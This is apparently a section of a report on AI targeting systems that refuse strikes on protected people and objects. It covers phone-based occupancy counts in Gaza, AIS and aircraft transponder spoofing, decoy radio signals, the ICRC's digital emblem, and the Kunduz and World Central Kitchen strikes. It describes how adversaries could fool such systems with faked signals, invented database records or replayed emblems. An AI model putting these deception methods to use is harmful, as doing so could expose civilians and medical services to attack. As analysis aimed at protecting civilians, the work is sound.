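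*Motivating the Rules of the Game* questions whether a stop-sign reader is any better if it resists tiny alterations but recognises fewer ordinary signs. The same doubt applies to systems that recognise ambulances. An army should test a system hardened against adversarial patterns on real ambulances that are muddy, damaged or half hidden before accepting it, because any war will have many such ambulances and may have none of the patterns.

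Human review ought to work unusually well against adversarial patterns, because most of them fool only the machine. A painted red cross can fool a person just as easily, but an officer who looks at a picture of a patterned rocket launcher will see a rocket launcher with strange markings. In the strike example with disguised targets, reviewing all of the roughly 209 refusals at two minutes each would take about seven hours, a small burden compared with losing 200 lawful targets. But the officer has to see the picture, not just the word "ambulance", and has to be willing to disagree with the machine. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment suggests that people who know a little about AI may defer to it too readily.

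## Faking the signs of civilian presence in phone and transponder data

Armies use phone signals to estimate how many residents are still at home in a district, and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast help tell civilian traffic from military. These data feed what soldiers call the pattern of life, a picture of who is normally where and when. An officer can check an image of a target by eye, but can't check an estimate that 24% of a district's residents are still at home the same way.

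An AI that refuses disproportionate strikes needs a count of the civilians near each target. It may allow an unlawful strike if real people are missing from the data, or refuse a lawful one if an enemy has added people who don't exist. Reporters and human rights investigators have gathered a good deal of evidence of missing civilians in such data in Gaza. There is no confirmed public case of an enemy adding fake ones.

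### Counting phones in Gaza

In October 2023, days after Israel told everyone in northern Gaza to leave, Israeli officers showed journalists a map that divided the territory into 620 blocks. The colour of each block showed how much of its population had left. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), the system behind the map reportedly tracked more than a million phones, partly by working out which cell towers each one could reach. The officers said the map influenced what the military could do in a block and which weapons it would use.

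In December 2024 The Washington Post described how a phone count entered strike decisions. A soldier told the newspaper that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for attacks on about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit used a simple formula:

estimated occupancy = people in the district now ÷ people who normally live there

The first number came from counting the phones connected to a nearby tower. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it. The soldier objected that the formula ignored children without phones and phones that were off or out of power. He said calling residents to see if they were home would have been more accurate but much slower.

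+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* (2025) reported a similar method, based on two intelligence sources. The sources said "green" meant that 0 to 20% of an area's population remained. The software applied the area's rate to each house, so a house where 10 people had lived before the war would appear to hold two. One source said the whole area the army was working on in Khan Younis was green, "and it clearly wasn't". The magazine also reported that three times as many civilians died in one bombed school as the army had estimated were there.

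The two accounts give different cut-offs, perhaps because they describe different units or different years. Both rely on a few anonymous sources, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools. It did find supporting data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently published it by mistake. For each of the 620 blocks, the code held information on population movements and past attacks, and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

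The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said an officer must approve every recommendation. In the soldier's account, too, a commander made the final decision. But a commander who sees only a green light can't tell whether the residents have left or their phones have died.

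### How people disappear from the data

Gaza's only power plant ran out of fuel on 11 October 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza Communications Blackout Imminent Due to Fuel Shortage* (2023) reports that air strikes had already destroyed an office of Paltel, the main telephone company. By early January 2024, Paltel had counted nine communications blackouts that covered the whole territory for at least 24 hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In wartime Gaza, a complicating burden*.

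The effect on the formula is easy to work out. If q is the true share of residents who remain, and s is the share of their phones that the network can still see, then software that converts phones to people at the pre-war rate will report

q × s

Suppose 60% of a district's residents are still there and 40% of their phones work. The software reports that 24% of residents remain and marks the district green. It would also mark a district green if nobody had left but three-quarters of the phones had gone silent.

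Phone sharing makes this worse. Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions for some 2.1 million people, so software that counted one person per phone would have shown a full district as half empty. Multiplying by the average number of people per phone can correct for that, but only while people's habits stay the same. If three families crowd into one flat and keep a single phone charged, the network may detect one phone instead of the six it used to detect. People also move to find a signal. Middle East Eye's *Gaza City communication blackout isolates 800,000 Palestinians* describes journalists climbing to rooftops and high ground to connect, which can make a phone appear in the wrong district.

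An accurate count for a district can still be badly wrong for a single house. Suppose 100 houses each held 10 people, and 80 households left while 20 stayed. The software applies the district's 20% occupancy rate to every house, so it estimates two people in each, although the occupied houses still hold ten. An army that waits until its target is at home will always hit one of those 20 houses, and will kill up to five times as many people as the software predicted. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel's military uses a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, and press reports say the place is often the family home.

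In May 2025 an air strike on a house in Khan Younis killed nine of a doctor's ten children, and their father later died of his wounds. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that the area had been evacuated. +972 Magazine gives no civilian estimate for that house, so we can't tell from this strike what the software predicted. The magazine's sources also blamed the army's willingness to accept civilian deaths, which a better count of civilians would not have changed.

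### Signals that armies fake

If phone activity is taken as a sign of civilians, an enemy could fake it to make an empty site look inhabited. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), warns more generally that enemies can plant false data in the environment "like cognitive land mines". Armies know how to fake radio signals, but in the public examples they nearly always imitate military targets, usually to draw enemy fire.

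The most detailed example comes from a US Army exercise in Germany in early 2025, reported in The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025). A brigade placed transmitters beside inflatable artillery guns. The opposing side picked up the signals, sent a drone or a scout to check, and fired at the decoys three times. The brigade's radars traced the shots back to the guns that had fired them. Sending a drone or a scout did not expose the decoys, because the brigade had faked both the signals and the guns.

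iTnews' *Defence trials AI radiocomms deception technology* reports that Australian forces tested an AI system that imitates the radio traffic of high-value targets, during an exercise in California. The US Army has tested tools that record everything a command post emits and rebroadcast it elsewhere, according to DefenseScoop. The closest project to false civilians is *Cyber/Radio Frequency Military Deception in Naval Operations*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, which designed training scenarios whose signals included Wi-Fi and commercial mobile phones. It shows that the US Navy has studied deception in places full of civilian signals. It doesn't show that anyone has used such signals to invent civilians, or that a targeting system would believe them.

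### False ships

Large ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which does not verify what they report. An AI that spares merchant ships might rely on these broadcasts, but people falsify them on a large scale.

*A new level of spoofed calls in Persian Gulf* (Huesmann, 2026), written for the marine insurers' union, reports more than 900 falsified voyages to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair between January 2025 and July 2026. Since the war with Iran began, false visits to the port have outnumbered real ones every month. The likely motive is to sell Iranian oil despite sanctions. False voyages fell to six in March 2026, when the fighting drove most tankers out of the Gulf. Huesmann attributes the drop to the lack of real ships to hide among. False phones may have the same weakness, since they would be most believable among many real ones,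 where an attack would endanger civilians anyway.

A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew intending to. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* explains that a transmitter can fool a ship's receiver by imitating navigation satellites. The receiver then passes the wrong position to the ship's AIS beacon. The maritime data company Windward counted more than 1,100 ships affected by interference in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war.

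Real merchant ships meanwhile disappeared from the data, as residents of Gaza had. On 21 April 2026 Windward found 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which only 74 were transmitting, according to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026). Some ships switch off their transponders because they are smuggling, and others because they fear attack, as the consultancy Wood Mackenzie inferred from ships crossing the strait. An AI that treated silence as a sign of hostility would endanger crews who had gone silent to protect themselves.

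### False aircraft

Aircraft identification signals also lack authentication. Reuters reported in February 2026 that a large Chinese military drone had made at least 23 flights since the previous August while transmitting other aircraft's registration numbers. It usually appeared as a Belarusian cargo plane, but sometimes as an executive jet, a North Korean passenger jet or a British fighter. The disguise visibly failed on 18 November, when the real Belarusian plane took off near Belarus while the drone was using its identity over the South China Sea.

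Analysts thought China might be testing decoys for an invasion of Taiwan, though they doubted that the signals would fully deceive military radar. Liu's *US spy planes posing as airliners* reports that Beijing made a similar accusation in 2020, saying US military aircraft had posed as civilian ones at least 100 times that year. None of these flights is known to have stopped an attack.

### Records with no signal behind them

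Someone who can write false records to a tracking database does not need to transmit a signal. The organisers of simulated sailing races fed invented yachts into a public ship-tracking site, where they appeared beside real traffic. The analyst Bjorn Bergman describes the case in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* and points out that ships at sea would not have detected the yachts, which existed only in the data.

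In February 2021 transponder data showed nine Swedish naval ships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. Bergman identified a pattern in the messages, searched for it elsewhere, and found suspect tracks for nearly 100 warships, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021. Satellite images confirmed that 15 of them were not where the data placed them. Nobody knows who made the tracks or how they entered the data.

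Whoever made these tracks invented warships where they might provoke a confrontation, while an enemy trying to prevent a strike would invent civilians. But an AI that consults a database of ships, phones or displaced families is open to the same kind of deception if it reads only the stored record, because it can't tell whether a sensor ever received a signal.

### How long it takes to find out

A deceiver can also stage ordinary life for a drone's camera, with washing on a line or people walking in and out of a depot. If fighters force civilians to do this, it is human shielding, and the civilians are really there. If the fighters pose as civilians themselves, the camera records the scene correctly, but the AI wrongly infers that civilians are present.

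| Deception | What could expose it | How long that takes | What public evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signal sent to a sensor | Radar or a camera that observes the place itself | Seconds for a radar in range; up to about two days for a public radar satellite over Europe | Real use, mainly to evade sanctions; no confirmed use to stop an attack |
| False record in a database | The original reception logs, or the owner of the ship or building | Minutes if the owner answers; months when Bergman had to search for the tracks | Real use, motive often unknown; no confirmed use to stop an attack |
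| Activity staged for a camera | A person on the ground, or surveillance that outlasts the performance | Probably hours to days | No confirmed case of invented civilians |

Evidence of false positions can also exist for months before anyone uses it. On 5 July 2025 the tanker Skipper probably began sending false positions in the Persian Gulf. Early the next morning, a radar satellite recorded empty water at the position the 333-metre ship was transmitting. Wood Mackenzie and others monitor such traffic commercially, but SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) set out the mismatch only after US forces had boarded the Skipper in December. By contrast, when false data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to Russian-occupied Crimea in June 2021, the ship was visible on a live webcam, still docked in Odesa.

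Planners would have to finish most of these checks before launching a missile. Even then, they could fail to detect civilians, as the attackers did at al-Jadida.

### Three sources and one phone network

Suppose an officer thinks a district is equally likely to be empty or inhabited, and then receives three reports. A phone count shows almost nobody there. A population estimate from a statistics office agrees. Staff ring 50 households, and none answers. If each report is four times as likely when the district is empty, and the three are independent, the odds that it is empty become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, so the officer would be about 98% sure.

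But all three reports depend on the phone network. The phone count and the calls come directly from it, and the statistics office may have taken its figures from the phone companies. (The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics' *740 Thousand Palestinians reside in the North of Gaza Strip* relied particularly on mobile-company data for its estimate.) The three reports should count as roughly one, which makes the officer 80% sure. If the local tower has lost power, all three would look the same whether or not anyone was there, so the officer is back at 50%.

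A power cut can take phones offline and also puts out the lights, so satellite pictures of lights at night are not an independent check on phone data. SARI Global (2025) found that detectable light had fallen by more than 85% in places such as Khan Yunis, where people were still living. A drone with a heat-sensing camera, or a scout, would add much more because it would fail for different reasons. An AI that combines sources needs information about where each one got its data, which a list of three agreeing reports does not provide.

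### An invented civilian and a missing one

Correcting one of these errors can worsen the other. If only 40% of phones in a district work, an analyst can count each one as 2.5 phones to account for civilians whose phones are silent, but every false phone would then count as 2.5 as well. If the analyst instead ignores half the phones in case they are false, a district where 48% of the people remain will appear to have only 24% remaining and turn green.

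Faked phone signals can lead an attacker to spare a command post, or a launcher that goes on to kill people. If a family's phones have dead batteries, the attacker can kill them without knowing they were there, and the mistake may never be discovered. +972 Magazine's sources said the army did not check after strikes how many civilians it had killed. Commanders would hear about a launcher that escaped, so they would have more reason to guard against faked signals than against missing ones.

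Civilians can't easily correct the data themselves. In November 2023, a Lebanese family about to flee the border area told their three girls to play in front of the house so that Israeli drones would see that children were travelling. Soon afterwards, an air strike hit their car and killed the girls and their grandmother, the Daily Herald reported. The family had no way to find out whether the children had gone unseen or had been seen and discounted.

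On the public evidence, an army should let phone data stop a strike but never use it to justify one. Working phones would be a reason to look more closely, but a lack of signals wouldn't count as evidence that civilians were absent until a source that doesn't depend on the phone network had confirmed it. An enemy could exploit this rule with false phones, and a mobile launcher might escape during the check. If the target were a fixed building, the army would lose only a few hours of a drone's time.

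## Authenticated emblems and the risk of disbelieving real civilians

Phone signals and transponder codes are easy to fake because nobody has to vouch for them. A sign of protection would be easier to trust if it carried proof of who had issued it. The ICRC is developing such a sign for computers, called the digital emblem, and engineers have proposed similar ones for buildings and vehicles. Signs like these could prevent many of the false refusals that fakes cause. But most civilians will never have such proof, and an army that gets used to seeing it may stop believing them.

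### How fakes destroy a sign's value

Suppose an army is considering 1,000 objects, of which 200 are protected and 800 are military. A sign of protection appears on 80% of the protected objects and, because a few people cheat, on 2% of the military ones. These numbers are illustrative. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an object with the sign is really protected:

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 91%

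If the enemy puts the sign on 40% of its military objects, the same calculation gives 33%.

| | Sign on 2% of military objects | Sign on 40% of military objects |
|---|---|---|
| Protected objects with the sign | 160 | 160 |
| Military objects with the sign | 16 | 320 |
| Chance that a marked object is protected | 91% | 33% |
| Chance that an unmarked object is protected | 5% | 8% |

The sign used to raise the odds that an object was protected 40-fold (80% divided by 2%), and now it only doubles them. The 160 genuine hospitals and ambulances have done nothing differently, but their sign is now much weaker evidence that they are protected. An army that reacted by ignoring the sign would put all 160 at risk. A marked object still has a 33% chance of being protected, which is far too high for an attacker to dismiss.

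### How the Authentic Digital Emblem works

The ICRC began work on a digital emblem in 2020 because hospitals and aid agencies depend on computers that look like any others to a hacker, and a red cross on the roof doesn't identify them. After almost four years of consultations, the organisation chose to concentrate on the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, designed ADEM.

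ADEM relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Anyone can create keys, so the signature alone doesn't show who the holder is, and somebody else has to vouch for them.

Linker and Basin, two of the designers, illustrate this with an imaginary aid group, the Free Doctors, in a war between two imaginary countries, Alicetan and Bobania. The Free Doctors publish a public key on their website and ask each country separately for an endorsement, a signed certificate stating that the key belongs to the Free Doctors and that they are entitled to claim protection. They then sign an emblem for each of their hospital's servers, giving the server's network address and the dates between which the emblem is valid.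 When Alicetan's software comes across the emblem, it checks the signatures, the dates and the address, and looks for an endorsement from its own government, ignoring any from Bobania.

So neither country has to trust the other, and no world body issues the emblems. D'Cunha and Vignati, who both work for the ICRC, consider this essential because the law already leaves each party to a conflict to authorise its own medical services to use the red cross.

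An endorsement can also limit what its holder may mark, for example to certain network addresses or to emblems that expire quickly, so a thief who stole the Free Doctors' key could not use it to protect an air-defence computer somewhere else. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) ranks the possible results of a check, from an emblem with no signature to one endorsed by an authority the checker trusts. It strongly advises against accepting an emblem whose only support is an unknown key.

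That advice is sensible, but it will hurt some genuine hospitals. When a war starts suddenly, a clinic may have no time to collect endorsements, and it may have no internet connection to request them. The design lets such a clinic send out an unsigned emblem as a stopgap, so its emblem will be least convincing in the first days of the war.

A hospital also needs an endorsement that its likely attacker trusts, and the most obvious source is the attacker's own government. That government might refuse, or take months to answer. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022) suggests that other trusted bodies could endorse the hospital instead. This would help only if the attacker's software were configured to accept their endorsements.

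### Checking without giving away an attack

People who check emblems are usually planning an attack, and they would stop checking if doing so alerted the target. An enemy could even put a false emblem on a military computer to detect anyone who checks it. Linker (2024) calls the solution covert inspection and compares it to looking at a hospital's red cross flag from a distance without anyone at the hospital noticing.

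In ADEM's original design, the protected computer sends its emblem to everyone who contacts it, so an attacker checking for one looks like any other visitor. An emblem can also be stored in the domain name system, the internet's public address book, where anyone can look it up. The operator of the server that answers the lookup might still see the request. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, accepts that some parties may notice a check if the person making it can't be picked out from a large enough group. Designers would have to state who could notice and when.

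Secret checking makes it harder to hold attackers to account. After an attack on a marked hospital, investigators might be able to prove that the emblem was available. To prove that the attacker had opened it, they would need a record of the check, which Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge is incompatible with undetectable checking. An attacker could therefore claim that its software never found the emblem, and no outsider could disprove it.

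### A state that endorses a fake

Tracing who misused an emblem is easier. An organisation using ADEM must put a fingerprint of its main public key into its website's security certificate, which is recorded in public logs. Linker points out that the organisation then can't show different keys to different armies, or later deny that a key was its own. If the Free Doctors signed an emblem for a server that guided drones, their signature would be evidence against them, though someone would still have to discover what the server was doing.

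A government might also invent a medical charity, endorse it and run military operations behind its emblem. The enemy would probably not be fooled, because it relies on its own endorsements. The danger is greater for the government's allies and for anyone who has agreed to accept its endorsements. ADEM's designers have considered adding independent public logs of endorsements, where a charity endorsed by only one state might attract suspicion.

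If soldiers routed an attack through the network of a real hospital with a valid emblem, logs would not reveal it. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) proposes a rival design that assumes either side might cheat. Its emblem is a proof that the device generates afresh, whereas ADEM's is a fixed statement. Neither design can mark a computer that does both medical and military work, because an emblem must mean that everything behind it is protected.

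### A list of soft targets

When the ICRC and the Australian Red Cross consulted 44 experts from 16 countries, the risk the experts raised most was that the emblem would help criminals and hostile states find hospitals. An attacker could compile a list of marked systems, or write malware that looks for emblems and damages any system that carries one. Rodenhäuser and colleagues report that most of the experts still thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Skilled attackers can already identify a hospital's network, so the emblem would mainly help less skilled ones.

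The ICRC's Laurent Gisel argues in Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* that when governments adopted the red cross in 1864, people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more fire than unmarked ones. He says the opposite happened. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a soldier in 1864 had to be within sight of an ambulance to shoot at it, while an extortion gang can attack many hospitals from another continent.

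The main safeguard is that hospitals can remove the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues want removal to leave no trace, though Rodenhäuser and colleagues warn that others may have recorded the emblem before it was removed. An AI that refuses to attack marked systems would have to account for hospitals that had removed their emblem out of fear, and those might be the ones in most danger.

### Tests and standards

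Several national Red Cross societies have tested a prototype. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC launched the project's second phase at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, with partners including the Swiss and Saudi governments and Microsoft. This phase will take several years and, according to Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, will test whether organisations can deploy, find and verify emblems in real conditions. Nobody yet knows what an emblem will cost, and Stéphane Duguin, who runs a Geneva foundation that works on cyberattacks, told Swissinfo that some organisations may be unable to afford one.

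The technical foundations are fairly strong. *ADEM* (2023), the paper that introduced the design, analysed its security against an adversary who can interfere with network traffic and found that its guarantees held. Standards are taking longer. An IETF working group started in July 2025 and planned to have its list of requirements ready for final comments by the end of November. The IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page still listed the requirements as a draft in July 2026, and the group had not adopted the ADEM specification.

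The law will also have to change. States could amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already covers the flashing blue light on medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. In October 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross societies encouraged the ICRC to continue its work on a digital emblem, but no state is yet bound to look for one.

### From servers to ambulances

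The digital emblem marks servers, networks and data, so a missile flying towards a hospital wouldn't scan for one. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), most of them at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, describe in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* what a version that missiles could detect might involve.

In their proposal, the hospital transmits a radar signal. The approaching weapon locates the source of the signal and checks a database for a protected site registered there. If it finds one, it sends a radio query to an electronic tag on the building and breaks off its attack when the tag responds. If the database doesn't respond, a person has to decide whether to attack. The weapon needs extra sensors and a working data link, and armies would have to refit or retire older weapons.

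A weapon would have little time for all this. Hinck and colleagues say that tags with their own power source can have a range of a few metres to several kilometres, depending heavily on the surroundings. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 2 kilometres in eight seconds. A standard certificate takes up one or two kilobytes, and a simple tag without a battery holds about one kilobyte, so the certificate would have to be made smaller to fit on such a tag. Sending a query would also give away the weapon's approach, which matters little for a missile about to arrive but a good deal for a drone meant to circle for an hour.

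A more basic weakness of a signature on a vehicle is that it can prove a health ministry approved the transmitter, but not what the transmitter is attached to. A building's certificate could state its coordinates, which the weapon could compare with its target's location. But ambulances move, so this check wouldn't stop soldiers from putting an ambulance's transmitter on a rocket launcher. They might also record the signal and replay it, unless the transmitter had to sign a reply to a new query from the weapon each time. Registering each ambulance's route would help, but it would also let a hostile army track ambulances in real time.

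Hinck and colleagues worry that invisible emblems would encourage cheating, because bystanders can photograph a false red cross but not a false radio signal. If a drone has a poor connection, its operators may never learn that it turned back because of an emblem. An enemy could also jam a real hospital's signal, leaving the hospital exposed to attack, and an army could switch off its weapons' receivers and blame a software fault.

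For people on foot, they suggest the reverse: every portable weapon in the world would carry a tag, and an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would put the burden of proof in the right place, since a farmer would need no equipment to be safe. But a fighter could very easily defeat the system by removing the tag.

### People who carry no emblem

The law reserves the red cross for medical services, military chaplains and certain humanitarian organisations. Families at home, market traders and bus passengers have no right to display it. The law still protects them, because the emblem only marks a protection that exists without it.

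These people are in danger if software counts a missing certificate against them. In the example with few fakes, an unmarked object had only a 5% chance of being protected, because most protected objects carried the sign. Suppose instead that only 10 of the 200 protected objects are medical, 8 of those have certificates, and the other 190 are homes and shops. With the same 16 fakes, an unmarked object has an almost 20% chance of being protected, about the same as before anyone looked for a sign. Software tuned on hospitals would estimate the risk of hitting a protected object at about a quarter of its true level.

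Rodenhäuser and colleagues warn that human operators might make the same mistake. They might look only for an emblem and treat its absence as permission to attack, despite their duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

A genuine emblem can also fail the check. Linker notes that someone who can interfere with a message in transit could invalidate one by changing a single bit of its signature. If a weapon treated invalid emblems as forgeries, a third party could turn it against a real hospital this way. The safest course is for the software to count a valid certificate as a strong reason to stop and to treat a missing or broken one as no information.

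Additional Protocol I supports the same conclusion, because it presumes civilian status in case of doubt. Article 50 states the rule for people, and Article 52 for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article quantifies the doubt required. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said it understood the rule on people to apply only where substantial doubt remained, and not to override a commander's duty to protect troops.

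The US law of war manual used to say that customary law contained no such presumption. Since July 2023 it has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A missing certificate does not indicate that a house is a military objective if the house could never have had one, so an American weapon that treated its absence as evidence would be hard to reconcile with the manual.

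The presumption of civilian status requires the attacker to produce evidence, even if most people in a war zone are not civilians. A family facing a drone doesn't have to prove that they are civilians, and they have no means of doing so.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which ran the hospital, had given the US military its coordinates days before, and they were on the no-strike list. Hinck and colleagues cite the attack as a case where sending coordinates to the warring parties was not enough.

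The US military's investigation found a chain of mistakes. The crew took off in a hurry without the no-strike list, and equipment failures then cut some of the aircraft's communications links. They were supposed to attack another building, which the Taliban had occupied. When the targeting system directed them to an empty field, they chose the hospital because it roughly matched the description they had heard. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice that the hospital was on it.

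A simple program at headquarters would have had both the coordinates and the list, and could have caught this by comparing them in a fraction of a second. A machine on the aircraft that could refuse orders would not have had the list, so it could have stopped the attack only if it refused to fire whenever the list was missing. That rule would have saved the hospital, but on another night a failed data link might leave troops under fire without support, and an enemy who learned of the rule would have a reason to jam the link. A certified beacon on the hospital roof might have worked without the list, provided the aircraft could receive its signal.

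### World Central Kitchen, 2024

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three World Central Kitchen cars one after another in central Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The food charity had agreed its movements with the Israeli military beforehand.

According to the military's inquiry, drone operators had earlier seen what they took to be a gunman on one of the aid lorries. When the cars drove away from a warehouse, officers assumed the cars were carrying gunmen. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the military said the drone's camera could not make it out in the dark. The officers directing the drones had failed to connect the cars with the agreed plan. The military dismissed two officers and said the strikes had broken its procedures.

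Here the sign and the record behind it were both genuine, but neither influenced the decision. A machine would have had good grounds to refuse if it had access to the agreed plan and the cars' position, but not if it had only the night camera. A medical certificate would not have helped either, because a food charity is not normally entitled to use the red cross emblem.

Access to the plan might still not have been enough. If the machine had relied on the officers' belief that gunmen had taken over the convoy, it could have treated the cars as having lost their protection, as it might treat a hospital that fighters were using. It would have needed to check what linked the figure on the lorry to the people in the cars, and to check again before the second and third strikes, because hitting one car gave no information about who was in the next.

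No enemy had forged a sign in either case. An army worried about false red crosses could easily design a machine that is very hard to fool but would still repeat both attacks.

### Who bears the error when a machine is hardened

Every way of hardening a machine against false signs leaves some errors, and who they affect depends on the method. The table uses figures from earlier examples where available.

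| Method | Effect on false signs | Who bears the errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only certified signs | Painted crosses and copied codes stop working | Genuine hospitals and ambulances whose certificate is missing, late or jammed |
| Require two sensors to agree before refusing | A disguise works 25% of the time, down from 50% | Patients, since the weapon spares 81% of real ambulances, down from 90% |
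| Delay the strike and look again | Many fakes come to light, especially on fixed sites | The attacker's troops, and civilians within range of a target that stays in action |
| Refer each case to a person | An officer may see through a disguise that fools software | The attacker if cases pile up; civilians if the officer approves everything |
| Raise the threshold for refusing | A disguise works 20% of the time, down from 80% | Victims of unlawful orders, since the machine refuses only 3 or 4 in 10, down from 9 |

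Accepting only certified signs can expose real hospitals and ambulances to attack, although it appears to exclude only cheats. In the example with many fakes, an army that respects every sign spares 160 protected objects and 320 military ones. Suppose that half of the 200 protected objects get certificates, all of them among the 160 with a sign, and that 16 of the military objects get certificates through stolen keys and corrupt endorsements. If the army now respects only certificates, it spares 100 protected objects and 16 military ones. It has regained 304 lawful targets and exposed 60 hospitals and ambulances that it used to spare.

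That is about five lawful targets for each protected object exposed, and a wartime commander might find the trade attractive. The people in the 60 hospitals and ambulances have no say in that decision. Many of them would probably be in poor or newly invaded places, where certificates are hardest to get. Accepting the trade would also strengthen the compliance paradox, in which an army learns to ignore medical signals because enemies exploit them.

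The army could treat an uncertified sign as a reason to check. In the example, it would have 364 such cases, which ten teams could examine in about 18 hours at half an hour each. For a warehouse or a bunker, that is a modest burden, and the attacker bears most of it. For a rocket launcher that will fire within minutes, a check that takes too long amounts to a refusal, and people in the town the launcher is aimed at may be harmed.

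The best method therefore depends on whether the target can wait. If it can, delay and referral are better than a higher threshold, because a mistake only delays the attack. If it can't, better evidence before launch, such as a scout's report or a no-strike list loaded into the system, helps both the army and the people under the emblem. Where no better evidence is available, raising the threshold transfers risk from the army to those people. A commander may sometimes be justified in accepting that, but should have to estimate how many real patients the new setting would expose as well as how many launchers it would catch.
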